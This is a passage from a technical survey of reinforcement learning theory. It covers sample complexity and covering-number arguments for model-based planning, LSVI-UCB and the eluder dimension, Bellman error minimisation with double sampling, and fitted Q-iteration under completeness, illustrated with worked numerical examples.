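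Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, go further and connect sample size to planning. A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) encodes each observation as a vector of k numbers and predicts the encoding of the next observation from the current one and the action. They measure regret as the lost probability of reaching a goal observation after H steps, and prove

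regret ≤ 2H · c₃ · √(pretraining error)

where c₃ is at least 1 and depends on how unevenly the data cover the observations. The pretraining error splits into an approximation error, which falls as k grows, and a sample error made of Rademacher complexities, which rises with k.

This result requires deterministic transitions, which make its bound uninformative when there are finitely many observations, unless the encoding has as many dimensions as there are possible next observations. Let k be the encoding's dimension and m the number of possible next observations. The approximation error is the sum of the squared singular values, beyond the k largest, of a matrix that records how often one observation follows another. In this setting, the matrix has one non-zero column for each possible next observation. These columns have length 1 and do not overlap, so all the non-zero singular values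 are 1 and the approximation error is m − k. When k is less than m, the bound is therefore at least 2, while regret cannot exceed 1. The finite-sample version also contains a constant that is at least 1 in this setting and does not shrink with more data.

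## Reusing the same data to learn and to plan, 2013–2026

A planner that uses a learned model computes a value function V̂* that is optimal for the estimated transition probabilities P̂. By the identity behind the simulation lemma, the error in the planned policy's value is a discounted sum of the terms (P̂ − P)V̂* along the real trajectory. Hoeffding's inequality bounds (P̂ − P)V for any V fixed before sampling, but V̂* depends on the same samples as P̂.

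The error can be much larger when V depends on the draws used to estimate the model. Suppose an action leads to each of S = 1,000 states with equal probability, values lie between 0 and 10, and the model P̂ is estimated from N = 1,000 draws. For a V fixed in advance, the standard deviation of (P̂ − P)V is at most 0.16. Someone who had seen the draws could set V to 10 at every state that came up more often than expected and to 0 elsewhere, making the error about 3.7. A planner does not look for such a V, but a proof has to show that it does not end up with one.

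Drawing fresh samples in every round of planning would avoid the problem but require more data. Phased Q-learning (1999), which does this, has a sample bound of order SA/((1−γ)⁷ε²) for S states, A actions and a loss of ε. With S = 1,000, A = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is of order 10¹¹ samples.

### Covering every value function

The direct remedy is to prove the bound for every value function the planner could output, as in fitted value iteration with reused samples. In a finite MDP, a value function assigns each of the S states a number between 0 and Vmax. A grid of 500 values has a point within 0.001·Vmax of any such number, so 500^S grid functions cover all value functions to that precision. The entropy, which is the logarithm of this count, is S·log 500, or about 6,200 for S = 1,000.

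Since (P̂ − P)V is linear in V, its maximum over the cube [0, Vmax]^S is at a corner, where every coordinate is either 0 or Vmax. It is therefore enough to control a smaller set of 2^S functions. The entropy of this set is S·log 2, or 693 for S = 1,000, which is still proportional to S.

The table gives the number of draws per state-action pair that Hoeffding's inequality requires to keep |(P̂ − P)V| below 1% of Vmax at all 10,000 pairs, with probability 0.95.

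| Value functions covered | Entropy | Draws per pair |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 0 | 64,500 |
| All, through a grid for one number | 6.2 | 149,000 |
| All, through the corners of the cube | 693 | 3.5 million |
| All, through a grid for every state | 6,215 | 49 million |

The second row relies on a construction that Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) introduced in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*.

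### One number for each state

The draws made at a state s affect the planner's values at all other states only through the number V̂*(s). In the three-state machine example, ten trial runs of the good machine, six of which ended in the good state, gave it a value of 1.667 in the model. If we replace the good state with one that never changes and gives a reward of 0.5 × 1.667 per step, its value at γ = 0.5 is still 1.667. The values of the worn and broken states also stay the same, at 0.833 and 0.417, although the trial runs now enter the model only through the number 1.667.

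Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a proof.

1. For a state s and a number u, build a copy of the estimated MDP in which s is absorbing and pays (1−γ)u at every step. Its value at s is u. Call its optimal value function V_{s,u}.
2. This copy uses no draws made at s. For a fixed u, V_{s,u} is therefore independent of the estimated probabilities P̂(·|s, a) for every action a, and the standard inequalities apply.
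3. If u = V̂*(s), then V_{s,u} = V̂*. The Bellman equation holds at s because (1−γ)u + γu = u, and the equations at all other states are the same as before.
4. Changing u by t changes the reward at one state by (1−γ)t, so it changes V_{s,u} by at most t everywhere. For the machine, moving u from 1.667 to the true 1.6 changes the other two values to 0.8 and 0.4.
5. Cover the possible values of u by a grid and apply the union bound over the grid points and the SA pairs. Some grid point lies close to V̂*(s), so the bound carries over to V̂* with a small extra error.

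The grid's size affects the bound only through its logarithm. Agarwal and colleagues place 1/(1−γ)² points in an interval around V*(s), or 100 points at γ = 0.9. Chen and colleagues spread N + 1 points over the whole range, so they don't need a preliminary bound on V̂*(s).

Hoeffding's inequality would still leave a factor of 1/(1−γ)⁴ in the number of samples. Bernstein's inequality lowers it to 1/(1−γ)³ because it uses the variance of the next value. As in the bounds that hardly depend on the horizon, the variance of the total reward limits the sum of these variances, here to order 1/(1−γ)² for rewards between 0 and 1. By Jensen's inequality, the discounted sum of the standard deviations is then at most √(2/(1−γ)³). At γ = 0.99 this bound is 1,414, compared with 5,000 if every step is assumed to have the largest possible standard deviation.

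The theorem guarantees a loss of at most ε in every state with a total of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The following figures are for S = 1,000, A = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1.

| Argument | Order of the total | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Cover of all value vectors | S²A/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10 billion |
| Absorbing states | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10 million |

Ten million samples give 1,000 per state-action pair. If next states are uniform over the 1,000 states, about 37% of them never appear among the draws for a given pair, so the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions is about 0.37. The simulation lemma then bounds the value error by 33, which is uninformative because values are at most 10. The planner can still find a good policy in this model, even though most of the individual probabilities are wrong, because the errors average out in the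 expectations of the few value functions that matter.

The result holds for any planning method. If the planner's policy is within ε′ of optimal in the estimated MDP, the loss grows by at most 9ε′/(1−γ), so planning to an accuracy of about (1−γ)ε is enough.

### How few samples are enough

Azar, Munos and Kappen had reached the same order of sample complexity in 2013 with a more careful uniform argument, but only for very accurate policies (small ε), which need many samples. Later work extended the result to larger ε.

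| Result | Largest loss ε covered | At γ = 0.9, S = 1,000 | Smallest total sample, A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and co-workers, 2013 | 1/√((1−γ)S) | 0.1 | 1 billion |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 1/√(1−γ) | 3.2 | 1 million |
| Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* | 1/(1−γ) | 10 | 100,000 |

The last row covers every meaningful sample size, since the loss can never exceed 1/(1−γ). Li and colleagues proved this result for a planner that first adds small random perturbations to the rewards. Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that it also holds without the perturbations.

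The gap between the last two rows comes from the variance term. Bernstein's inequality gives a bound in terms of the variance of V̂*, but the bound on the summed variances applies to the policy's true value function. The difference between these variances contains the error being bounded. Agarwal and colleagues move that error to the left side of the inequality, which works only if N is at least of order 1/(1−γ)². Chen and colleagues, in their monograph, expand the variance of V̂* with the Bellman equation of the estimated MDP. The error then enters only through its square root, so it can be moved to the left side for any N.

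No method can improve on this order. Chen and colleagues show this with a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with probability p. Once it ends, there is no further reward, so its value is 1/(1 − γp). At γ = 0.9, p = 0.963 gives 7.50 and p = 0.967 gives 7.73. With 300 draws per pair, every estimator has a probability above 0.1 of being off by more than 0.1 in at least one of the two cases. The required number of draws grows like 1/((1−γ)³ε²), because a process that lasts 1/(1−γ) steps rarely ends, which makes its survival probability hard to estimate.

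The difficulty disappears when the horizon H is fixed and each step has its own draws. Planning runs backwards, so the value function at step h + 1 depends only on draws for later steps. It is therefore independent of the draws for step h, and no cover is needed. However, every step must be sampled separately, for a total of SAH⁴/ε² draws. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step and the planner pools the draws, the dependence returns.

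### Optimistic value functions

An agent that collects its own data faces a stronger form of dependence, because its earlier estimates determine which states it visits. Its performance is usually measured by regret, the total reward it loses relative to the best policy over all T steps. Many algorithms keep regret low through optimism, which means acting as though uncertain actions were as good as the data allow.

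Neu and Pike-Burke (2020) prove in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that, for a wide family of confidence sets, planning in the most favourable model in the set is equivalent to adding a bonus to estimated values. The bonus is the largest amount by which a model in the set can raise the expected next value.

The choice of set still affects the regret. UCRL2, which uses a set of models, has regret of order S√(H³AT), while UCB-VI, which uses bonuses, has H√(SAT). For S = 1,000 and H = 10, UCRL2's is 100 times as large. A factor of √S ≈ 32 arises because its bound covers every value function at once, as the cover of all value vectors does. The remaining √H arises because UCRL2 treats the variance more crudely.

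Neither bound helps when S is very large. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces S with d, the number of features. In its linear MDP, the probability of moving from (s, a) to s′ at step h is the inner product of a known feature vector φ(s, a) with an unknown vector μ_h(s′), and the reward is also linear in φ. The expected value of any function V at the next state is therefore linear in φ. Before each episode, the paper's algorithm, LSVI-UCB, works backwards through the steps.

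1. Add up φφᵀ over the state-action pairs visited at step h in earlier episodes, and add the identity matrix. Call the result Λ.
2. Regress reward + V_{h+1}(next state) on φ, with a small penalty on the size of the weights. Call the weights w.
3. Set Q_h = min{ w·φ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), H } and let V_h be its maximum over actions.

The agent then acts greedily. The bonus shrinks like one over the square root of the effective number of samples in the direction φ, which is 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). If β is large enough, Q_h never falls below the true Q*.

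Backward planning does not remove the dependence here. The next state recorded at step h is also the state in which the agent chose its action at step h + 1, so V_{h+1} depends on it. Jin and colleagues therefore need a bound that holds for every V_{h+1} the algorithm could produce. They use a cover in the largest-gap distance because the data are sequential.

### The entropy of the bonus

Write A for β²Λ⁻¹ (no longer the number of actions). Every value function the algorithm produces has the form

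V(x) = min{ max over a of [ w·φ(x, a) + √(φ(x, a)ᵀ A φ(x, a)) ], H }

Compare two such functions. The minimum and the maximum cannot widen the gap between them, and |√x − √y| is at most √|x − y|. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, the two functions differ by at most

‖w₁ − w₂‖ + √‖A₁ − A₂‖

at any state. An ε-cover therefore needs the weights to within ε/2 and the matrix to within ε²/4. Let L bound the length of w, and B bound β. Volume arguments for a ball of d dimensions and one of d² dimensions then give

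log N(ε) ≤ d·log(1 + 4L/ε) + d²·log(1 + 8√d·B²/ε²)

For d = 10, H = 10, 10,000 episodes and ε = 0.01, with β = dH√(log(2dT/0.05)) ≈ 418, the weights contribute about 142 to the entropy and the matrix about 2,450. Nearly all the entropy therefore comes from the bonus, which is used only to guide exploration.

The algorithm's β must be at least as large as the error bound that this entropy produces, but a larger β also enlarges the class and so raises the entropy. The entropy grows only logarithmically with β, so a large enough constant in front of dH satisfies the condition.

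For a fixed V, the squared error after k episodes is at most of order H²·(d log k + log(1/δ)). The error is measured in the Λ⁻¹ norm, which weighs the error in each direction relative to the data there. Covering the possible V adds H²·log N(ε) to this bound, and the d² term in log N(ε) raises β from order √d·H to order d·H. In the example, the error bound rises from 140 to about 1,070.

The step from β to regret is the same as in linear bandits, the one-step version of the problem. The sum of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ over the visited features at one step is at most of order d·log T, because each visit to a poorly known direction makes that direction better known. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonuses over all steps sum to about β√(dHT). With β = dH the regret is

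√(d³H³T)

and with β = √d·H it would be √(d²H³T). The bonus matrix is thus responsible for an extra √d in regret, or d times as many episodes for the same average loss.

A linear MDP can have infinitely many unknown parameters, since μ_h assigns a separate vector to every next state. No finite sample determines its transition probabilities in total variation. The algorithm avoids estimating them by controlling P_hV only for V in the class above, which has d + d² parameters.

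### Removing the extra factor

ELEANOR, another algorithm from 2020, has regret of order dH√T, but Neu and Pike-Burke point out that it must solve a complex optimisation problem in every episode. An efficient method with the same rate took longer to find. The original proof in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu et al., 2022) had a flaw in how it constructed the optimistic value function. He et al. (2023) pointed out the flaw and supplied a different construction, which Hu et al. then adopted.

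The central idea is to split the estimated value function into two parts:

V_{h+1} = V* + (V_{h+1} − V*)

The first part is fixed, so it needs no cover and contributes only a factor of √d. The second part needs a cover, but both it and its variance shrink as the agent learns. A Bernstein-type inequality multiplies the entropy by that variance, so the second part's contribution to regret grows more slowly than √T. To make use of this, the regression gives less weight to transitions whose next value is very uncertain.

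The variance argument works best if the optimistic estimates never rise from one episode to the next, which the algorithm can ensure by taking the minimum over all past estimates. But a minimum of m functions has about m times the entropy of one. If the estimate changed in each of K episodes, the entropy would grow in proportion to K, and the bound would be useless.

The algorithm solves this by recomputing its estimates only when the determinant of Λ has doubled at some step. The determinant is at most (1 + K/d)^d, so with d = H = 10 and K = 10,000 this happens at most about 1,000 times. The entropy of the minimum is then around 2.6 million and grows only logarithmically with further episodes. Because this is still far larger than 10,000, the second part becomes negligible only after millions of episodes at least. The √d improvement in the rate therefore appears only at large sample sizes.

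The same tools also work for policies that must withstand changes in the transition probabilities after training. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2024) combines variance weights, monotone estimates and rare switching. This lowers the average loss per episode from order d²H²/√K to dH·min(1/ρ, H)/√K, where ρ is the size of the changes allowed.

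### The eluder dimension

Covering numbers alone cannot measure how hard exploration is. Suppose at most one of 1,000 actions gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. The class contains 1,001 reward functions, including the one that is zero everywhere, and its entropy is only 6.9. If the data already include every action several times, the agent has enough information to find the best one. But an agent that must collect its own data may have to try nearly all 1,000 actions, because each failure rules out only the action tried.

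The eluder dimension, introduced by Russo and Van Roy in 2013, measures this. An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, ..., x_n if any two functions in F whose squared differences on those inputs sum to at most ε² also differ by at most ε at x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no input is ε′-dependent on those before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε. In the example it is 1,000, because the function that gives a nonzero reward only for action i agrees with the zero function on every other action. For linear functions of d features it is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor. Step functions on an interval have an infinite eluder dimension, although they have small covers on any fixed sample.

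For an agent that chooses inputs one at a time and observes noisy values, regret bounds multiply this number by the metric entropy.

1. Keep every function whose squared distance from the least-squares fit, summed over past inputs, is at most b². For the true function to stay in this set, b² must be of the order of the noise variance times log N.
2. Act on the most optimistic function in the set. If the true function is in the set, the loss at an input x is at most the width there, meaning the largest difference between two members of the set.
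3. Suppose the width at x exceeds ε. Then two members differ by more than ε at x, while their squared differences over all past inputs sum to at most 4b². Every separate group of past inputs on which x is ε-dependent accounts for more than ε² of this sum, so there are fewer than 4b²/ε² such groups.
4. Let D be the eluder dimension and n the number of inputs with width above ε. Put these inputs one by one into about n/D groups, always adding an input to a group on which it does not depend. No group can hold more than D of them, so some input must eventually depend on every group. Hence n is at most about D·(4b²/ε² + 1).
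5. Sort the widths by size. By the count in step 4, the j-th largest is about 2b√(D/j), and over T inputs they sum to about 4b√(DT).

Regret is therefore of order √(D · log N · T). The entropy determines how many functions remain plausible after a given amount of data, and the eluder dimension determines how often a plausible function can still be wrong about a new input.

For linear functions, D and log N are both about d, which gives d√T. In LSVI-UCB, the feature directions again contribute d, but the entropy is d², so the square root of their product is d^(3/2).

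With general function classes, the covers become a problem again because the natural bonus, the width, depends on the entire data set and has no short description like Λ. In 2020, Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang computed the width from a small weighted subsample of the data so that the bonuses would have manageable entropy. The Bellman–eluder dimension, introduced a year later, applies the same counting argument to Bellman errors.

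### Covering policies for concave objectives

Some objectives, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible or matching the states an expert visits, are not sums of rewards. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) treats them as concave functions of the occupancy measure, which gives the probability of each state-action pair at each step. The algorithm estimates the occupancy measure of its current policy and uses the gradient of the objective at that estimate as a temporary reward. It then evaluates the policy optimistically for that reward and improves it by a gradient step.

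The first version of the algorithm estimates the occupancy measure by averaging over new trajectories, which it collects with the current policy in every iteration. The averages are therefore independent of how the policy was chosen, and the total number of trajectories is of order ε^(−4). The second version adds one trajectory per iteration to a buffer and estimates the occupancy measure from the whole buffer by regression, one time step after another. Since the current policy depends on the data in the buffer, the estimate has to be accurate for all policies in the class at once. For classes with bounded covering numbers, the total falls to order ε^(−2). At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the first version needs 100 million trajectories and the second needs 10,000.

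Log-linear policies, which choose action a with probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ(s, a)) for some features ψ, can have small covers because nearby parameters give similar policies. If the features have length at most 1 and θ moves by t, every action's probability changes by a factor between e^(−2t) and e^(2t). A cover of the parameters therefore gives a cover of the policies. With ten parameters, a ball of radius 1,000 and t = 0.001, the volume bound gives an entropy of about 145. Greedy policies lack this property because a small change in the parameters can switch the chosen action.

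In linear MDPs, the transition model that Lin and colleagues estimate has a coefficient vector for every next state in the buffer, so the number of parameters grows with the data. The covering number of the value functions computed from such a model would therefore grow with every trajectory. They avoid this by comparing the estimated rewards and value functions with those that the true transition model would give, and their bound depends on neither the number of states nor the size of the buffer. The ε^(−2) rate still holds, but in both settings only up to a projection error that depends on how well the policy class can represent the improved policies.

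## Completeness, coverage and the double-sampling problem, 2019–2026

Fitted iteration and planning in a learned model both compute a value function through many backups. An agent could instead search its function class F for the function that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman equation. Minimising the squared error on sampled transitions, as in ordinary regression, favours the wrong function, and more data do not correct this.

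### The bias from one sampled next state

Suppose a start state leads with equal probability to state A, which gives a reward of 0, or to state B, which gives a reward of 1, and the episode then ends. Without discounting, the true values are ½ for the start state, 0 for A and 1 for B. At each visited state, a candidate value function's error is the difference between its value there and the reward plus its value at the next state in the data. Its score is the sum of the squared errors along the episode.

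| Candidate | Start | A | B | Squared error at the start | Squared error at A or B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Wrong values | ½ | ¼ | ¾ | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 |

The true value of the start differs by ½ from the true value of whichever state comes next. The wrong values for A and B are closer together, so the same start value differs from each by only ¼. These wrong values give the lowest possible expected score.

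In general, write V_f(s) for the largest value of f over the actions at s, and ‖·‖ for the root mean square under the data distribution. If the reward depends only on the state and action, then

average of (f(s, a) − r − γV_f(s′))² = ‖f − Tf‖² + γ² · average of Var(V_f(s′))

where the variance is over the next states that can follow the same (s, a). The last term does not shrink with more data. As Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out, it wrongly penalises functions whose values differ a lot between possible next states. In the example, the score of 1/4 for the true values is all variance, while the 1/8 for the wrong values is half Bellman error and half variance.

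Fitted Q-iteration avoids the bias because it takes the value of the next state from the previous fit. The variance is then the same for every candidate in the regression, so it does not affect the choice.

### From Bellman error to policy loss

Duan, Jin and Li treat the search for a small Bellman error as a problem in statistical learning theory in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Episodes last H steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each step h has its own class F_h, with values between −H and H, and its own n rows from a distribution μ_h. A candidate f consists of one function per step, with f_{H+1} = 0, and its Bellman error is

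E(f) = (1/H) · Σ ‖f_h − Tf_{h+1}‖²

If C is the concentrability coefficient, the policy π_f that is greedy for f satisfies

V* − V^{π_f} ≤ 2H · √(C · E(f))

at the start state. The proof has three steps.

1. The policy π_f takes the action with the largest f₁, so f₁ is at least as large there as at the optimal action. The loss is therefore at most (V* − f₁ at the optimal action) + (f₁ at π_f's action − V^{π_f}).
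2. Along a policy's trajectory, the gap between f₁ and the policy's value is the expected sum of the one-step differences between f_h and the reward plus f_{h+1}. For π_f these are exactly the Bellman errors f_h − Tf_{h+1}. For the optimal policy, the maximum inside T can only change the sum in the direction that keeps the bound valid.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected sum of H errors is at most the square root of H times the sum of their mean squares. Moving from the policy's distribution to the data costs a factor of C, which gives H·√(C·E(f)) for each of the two policies.

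With H = 10 and C = 5, a loss of at most 1 requires E(f) ≤ 0.0005, or a root-mean-square error of 0.022 per step. The multiplier grows linearly with the horizon, rather than quadratically as in the bound for fitted value iteration, because the policy uses each f_h only to choose the action at step h. In fitted value iteration, the policy that is greedy for the last fit acts at every step.

### Two next states for each row

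A simulator, or a system that the agent can return to an earlier state, can supply a second independent next state s̃′ for each row. Baird suggested using such pairs in 1995. Half the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, their variance, so

(f_h(s, a) − r − V(s′))² − ½ · (V(s′) − V(s̃′))²

with V the largest value of f_{h+1} over actions, has the squared Bellman error as its mean. In the example the correction subtracts 1/4 from the score of the true values and 1/16 from that of the wrong ones. This leaves 0 and 1/16, and the true values win.

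Duan and colleagues prove that the candidate f̂ with the smallest corrected average satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E(f̂) ≤ min E(f) + c · H²√(log(1/δ)/n) + c · Σ [ R(F_h) + R(V_{h+1}) ]

where c is a constant, R is the Rademacher complexity and V_{h+1} is the class of maxima over actions of functions in F_{h+1}. The corrected loss is a quadratic function of three numbers: f_h(s, a) and the two sampled targets. Its slope is at most 4√3·H, and a version of the contraction lemma for several inputs bounds the complexity of the losses by the complexities of the three parts.

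The theorem holds even if F is far from the optimal value function and the data cover almost nothing. Coverage matters only in the lemma that converts Bellman error into policy loss.

### One next state and two candidates

Duan and colleagues use a class of only two functions to show that no algorithm has such a guarantee when each row of data contains a single next state.

An episode goes from a fixed start to one of S equally likely middle states, and then to one of four final states. Each final state has two labels, j and k, each +1 or −1, and each middle state has a random hidden sign. There are two possible worlds. In world A, the product jk equals the hidden sign with probability (1+ε)/2, and in world B, k equals it with that probability. Both candidate value functions give every middle state the value ½. Candidate A gives a final state the value (k+1)/2, and candidate B gives it (jk+1)/2.

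In world A, k is a fair coin at every middle state, so candidate A's final values average ½ and its Bellman error at the middle states is zero. The label product jk is biased towards the hidden sign, so candidate B's final values average ½ + ε/2 or ½ − ε/2, and its squared Bellman error is ε²/4. In world B, candidate B has zero error and candidate A has squared error ε²/4.

A single row from a middle state gives no information about which world produced it, because the hidden sign is random and all four final states are equally likely in both worlds. Only rows that share a middle state are informative. The product jk agrees between two such rows with probability (1+ε²)/2 in world A and ½ in world B. Among n rows there are about n²/(2S) such pairs, and detecting a bias of ε² takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ of them, so n must be of order √S/ε². For every algorithm, there is therefore a problem of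 this kind in which its Bellman error exceeds the best candidate's by at least a constant times min(1, √S/n).

With a trillion middle states, ε = 0.1 and one next state per row, any algorithm given ten million rows picks the wrong candidate more than a third of the time. If each row has two next states, about 54,000 rows are enough to pick the right candidate with probability 0.95, regardless of the number of middle states. The lower bound holds even when the data come from the only policy's own distribution, which makes the coverage coefficient C equal to 1, and the algorithm is given that distribution.

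A class with two members has entropy 0.69, so no bound that depends only on entropy can hold with single samples. Neither candidate matches the rewards in the final states, and the better one still has a Bellman error of 1/6, so the example does not show that containing the true value function is too weak a condition.

### Fitted Q-iteration under completeness

Fitted Q-iteration has a guarantee with single samples because it makes an extra assumption about the class. Suppose the inherent Bellman error, measured as a mean square, is at most ε₀ at every step. Bellman completeness is the case ε₀ = 0. Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm regresses r + V(s′) on (s, a), and Duan and colleagues obtain

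E(f̂) ≤ ε₀ + 8 · Σ R(F_h) + 4H²√(2 log(2H/δ)/n)

For linear functions of d features, R(F_h) is at most H√(2d/n). With d = 10, H = 10, C = 5 and δ = 0.05, reducing E(f̂) to 0.0005 takes about 10¹⁴ rows per step.

Localisation lowers this number. The variance of the difference in loss between f_h and the best fit is at most 32H² times the sum of 2ε₀ and the difference in expected loss. The result is

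E(f̂) ≤ ε₀ + c√(ε₀Δ) + cΔ, with Δ = H · Σ r*_h + H² log(H/δ)/n

where r*_h is the critical radius of F_h, here on the scale of squared distances. For linear functions it is at most 2d/n, and in the example Δ falls to 0.0005 at about 5 million rows per step. The theorem leaves the constant c unspecified, so the true gain is smaller than the ratio of these two numbers suggests. The middle term appears because a class that misses the backup leaves some noise in the comparison even at the best fit.

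If only s of the d features matter, the critical radius is of order s·log d/n, provided the features are normally distributed and not too strongly correlated. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, s·log d is 92, about a hundredth of d. For kernel classes, the critical radius depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay. If the i-th eigenvalue is of order i^(−α), with α > 1, the critical radius is of order n^(−α/(1+α)).

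The proof treats f̂_{h+1} as fixed when it bounds the regression error at step h, which is valid only if each step has its own independent samples. If the samples came from complete episodes, the bound would have to hold uniformly over f_{h+1}.

### A helper class

Antos and colleagues removed the variance with a second function, which the algorithm chooses to fit the target as well as possible. Duan and colleagues analyse a version in which this function g comes from its own class G. The algorithm picks the f that minimises, after maximising over g, the average of

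(f_h(s, a) − r − V(s′))² − (g_h(s, a) − r − V(s′))²

If G contains Tf_{h+1}, the error of the best g is just the variance, and subtracting it from the error of f leaves the squared Bellman error of f. The search then satisfies the same kind of bound as with two next states, plus terms for the complexity of G and the error ε₀ with which G represents backups, and F itself no longer has to be complete.

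The two-candidate example lacks a small helper class. The backup of the wrong candidate is ½ + ε/2 or ½ − ε/2 at each middle state, depending on that state's hidden sign. If the signs are unknown, the helper class must contain all 2^S patterns, so its entropy is about 0.69·S.

A poor helper class can hide errors. In the two-state example where fitted iteration diverges, with functions (w, 2w) and uniform data, the true squared Bellman error at γ = 0.9 is 0.34w². If G is the same class as F, the best g is the next fit, which has weight 1.08w. The method then subtracts too much and measures an error of only 0.016w². It still correctly chooses w = 0, but sampling noise can easily hide such a small difference. At γ = 5/6, the measured error is zero for every w.

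For G = F, Chen and Jiang prove that if the minimum of the minimax objective is zero, its solution is a fixed point of fitted Q-iteration, though the iteration need not reach it. If the minimum is positive, fitted Q-iteration has no fixed point and oscillates.

They also bound the number of rows for finite classes and discounted problems. If F is complete, fitted Q-iteration run for many rounds loses at most ε·Vmax once n is of order

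C · log(|F|/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

and the minimax method has the same bound with |F||G| in place of |F|. For an absolute loss ε and fixed Rmax, this grows as C/((1−γ)⁶ε²), far more slowly than the number in Munos and Szepesvári's theorem.

The localised version of the minimax bound also requires that a small Bellman error imply that f_h is close to the best candidate at every step, so that the set of plausible functions shrinks. Duan and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that if an agent starts from the data distribution at any step and then follows any policy, the ratio of its distribution to the data distribution stays bounded at later steps. They conjecture that a bound that depends on the separate complexities of F and G needs some assumption like this.

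The helper class G can also represent Tf less accurately when f is far from the solution. A squared error of at most ε₀ + ζE(f), for some ζ < 1, is enough.

### Where Dudley's integral enters

All these bounds contain Rademacher complexities, which Dudley's integral bounds using covering numbers. The two-sample bound and the minimax method also require a bound on the complexity of the maxima over actions. Duan and colleagues show that taking the maximum over A actions multiplies the complexity of a class by at most √2·A, or about 141 for 100 actions. A cover in the largest-gap distance avoids this factor because taking maxima cannot widen the largest gap between two functions, so the same integral bounds the complexities of both F_{h+1} and V_{h+1}.

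A product of two classes appears when the aim is only to estimate the value of one fixed policy π. Let w*(s, a) be the ratio of the policy's discounted visits to the data distribution, and let J be (1−γ) times the expected discounted reward. For any function q,

(1−γ) · average of q at the start − J = average over the data of w*(s, a) · [q(s, a) − r − γq(s′, π)]

where q(s′, π) is the average of q over the actions that π takes in s′. The next state enters linearly, not squared, so a single sample gives an unbiased average and the variance term never appears. Uehara and colleagues use this by choosing the q for which the right side is smallest in absolute value, under the worst weight w from a class W. If W contains w* and the class Q contains the true function of π, the estimate of J is accurate without any completeness assumption.

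The error depends on the complexity of all the products w·(−q + γq′), where q′ is the value of q at the next state. Suppose the weights are at most C_W and the values at most C_Q. Changing w by t changes the product by at most (1+γ)C_Q·t, and changing q by t changes it by at most (1+γ)C_W·t. Therefore

log N(u, products) ≤ log N(u / (2(1+γ)C_Q), W) + log N(u / (2(1+γ)C_W), Q)

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so Dudley's integral for the products splits into one integral for W and one for Q.

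For linear classes with ten parameters each, C_W = 5, C_Q = 10 and γ = 0.9, the products are at most D = 95 and the entropy is at most 20·log(6D/u). The integral then gives a complexity of about 11·95·√(20/n), which drops below 0.05, on a scale where J lies between 0 and 1, after about 9 billion rows. The factor of 95 is the product of the two ranges, so the range bound and the coverage of the data both multiply the error.

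The methods have different rates for entropy u^(−p). The table assumes that all approximation errors are zero and omits logarithms. The first two rows concern the loss of a learned policy, and the last concerns the error in the value of a fixed policy.

| Method | d parameters | p < 2 | p > 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two next states, or fitted Q-iteration without localisation | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/(2p)) |
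| Fitted Q-iteration with localisation | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/(2+p)) | n^(−1/(2p)) |
| Value of one policy, with w* in W and its value function in Q | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/p) |

For Lipschitz functions on an interval, where p = 1, halving the error takes 16, 8 and 4 times as much data in the three rows. The method in the last row converges fastest because the error in J is an average of Bellman errors, whereas the other methods bound a mean square and then take its root.

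The drawback is that the method may learn nothing else. If W contains only w*, there is a single equation, and many wrong functions satisfy it. Uehara and colleagues give the example of all functions α₁q + α₂, where q is the true function. Every solution in this family has the right average at the start, but most are wrong elsewhere.

They also combine the two estimates by adding to the starting value of q̂ the weighted average of its residuals, r − q̂(s, a) + γq̂(s′, π), with weights ŵ. The remaining bias is a product of the errors in ŵ and q̂. Suppose both classes contain the true functions and satisfy completeness conditions, and small Bellman errors imply small errors in the functions. If ŵ and q̂ are fitted on one half of the data and evaluated on the other, and the halves then swap roles, the leading error is √(2·v·log(1/δ)/n), where v is the variance of the true weighted residual.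 Neither covering number appears in this term. The term dominates if the product of the error rates of ŵ and q̂ is smaller than n^(−1/2), so a smooth weight can compensate for a rough value function. For example, a value function with 3 orders of smoothness in ten dimensions has a rate of n^(−0.19), so the weight needs more than 8.3 orders of smoothness.

### When a larger class is worse

Adding functions to a class can only help it contain the optimal value function. But as Chen and Jiang stress, it can break completeness, because the class must then contain the Bellman backup of each new function.

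The two-state example, where V* is zero, shows the effect.

| Class F | Complete? | Fitted iteration at γ = 0.9 with uniform data |
|---|---|---|
| The zero function only | yes | returns V* at once |
| All functions (w, 2w) | no | diverges unless w = 0 |
| All functions (w, 2w) and all constants | yes | converges to V* |

The backup of (w, 2w) is the constant 2γw, which is not in the middle class. Adding the constant functions to that class fixes this, because the backup of a constant c is the constant γc.

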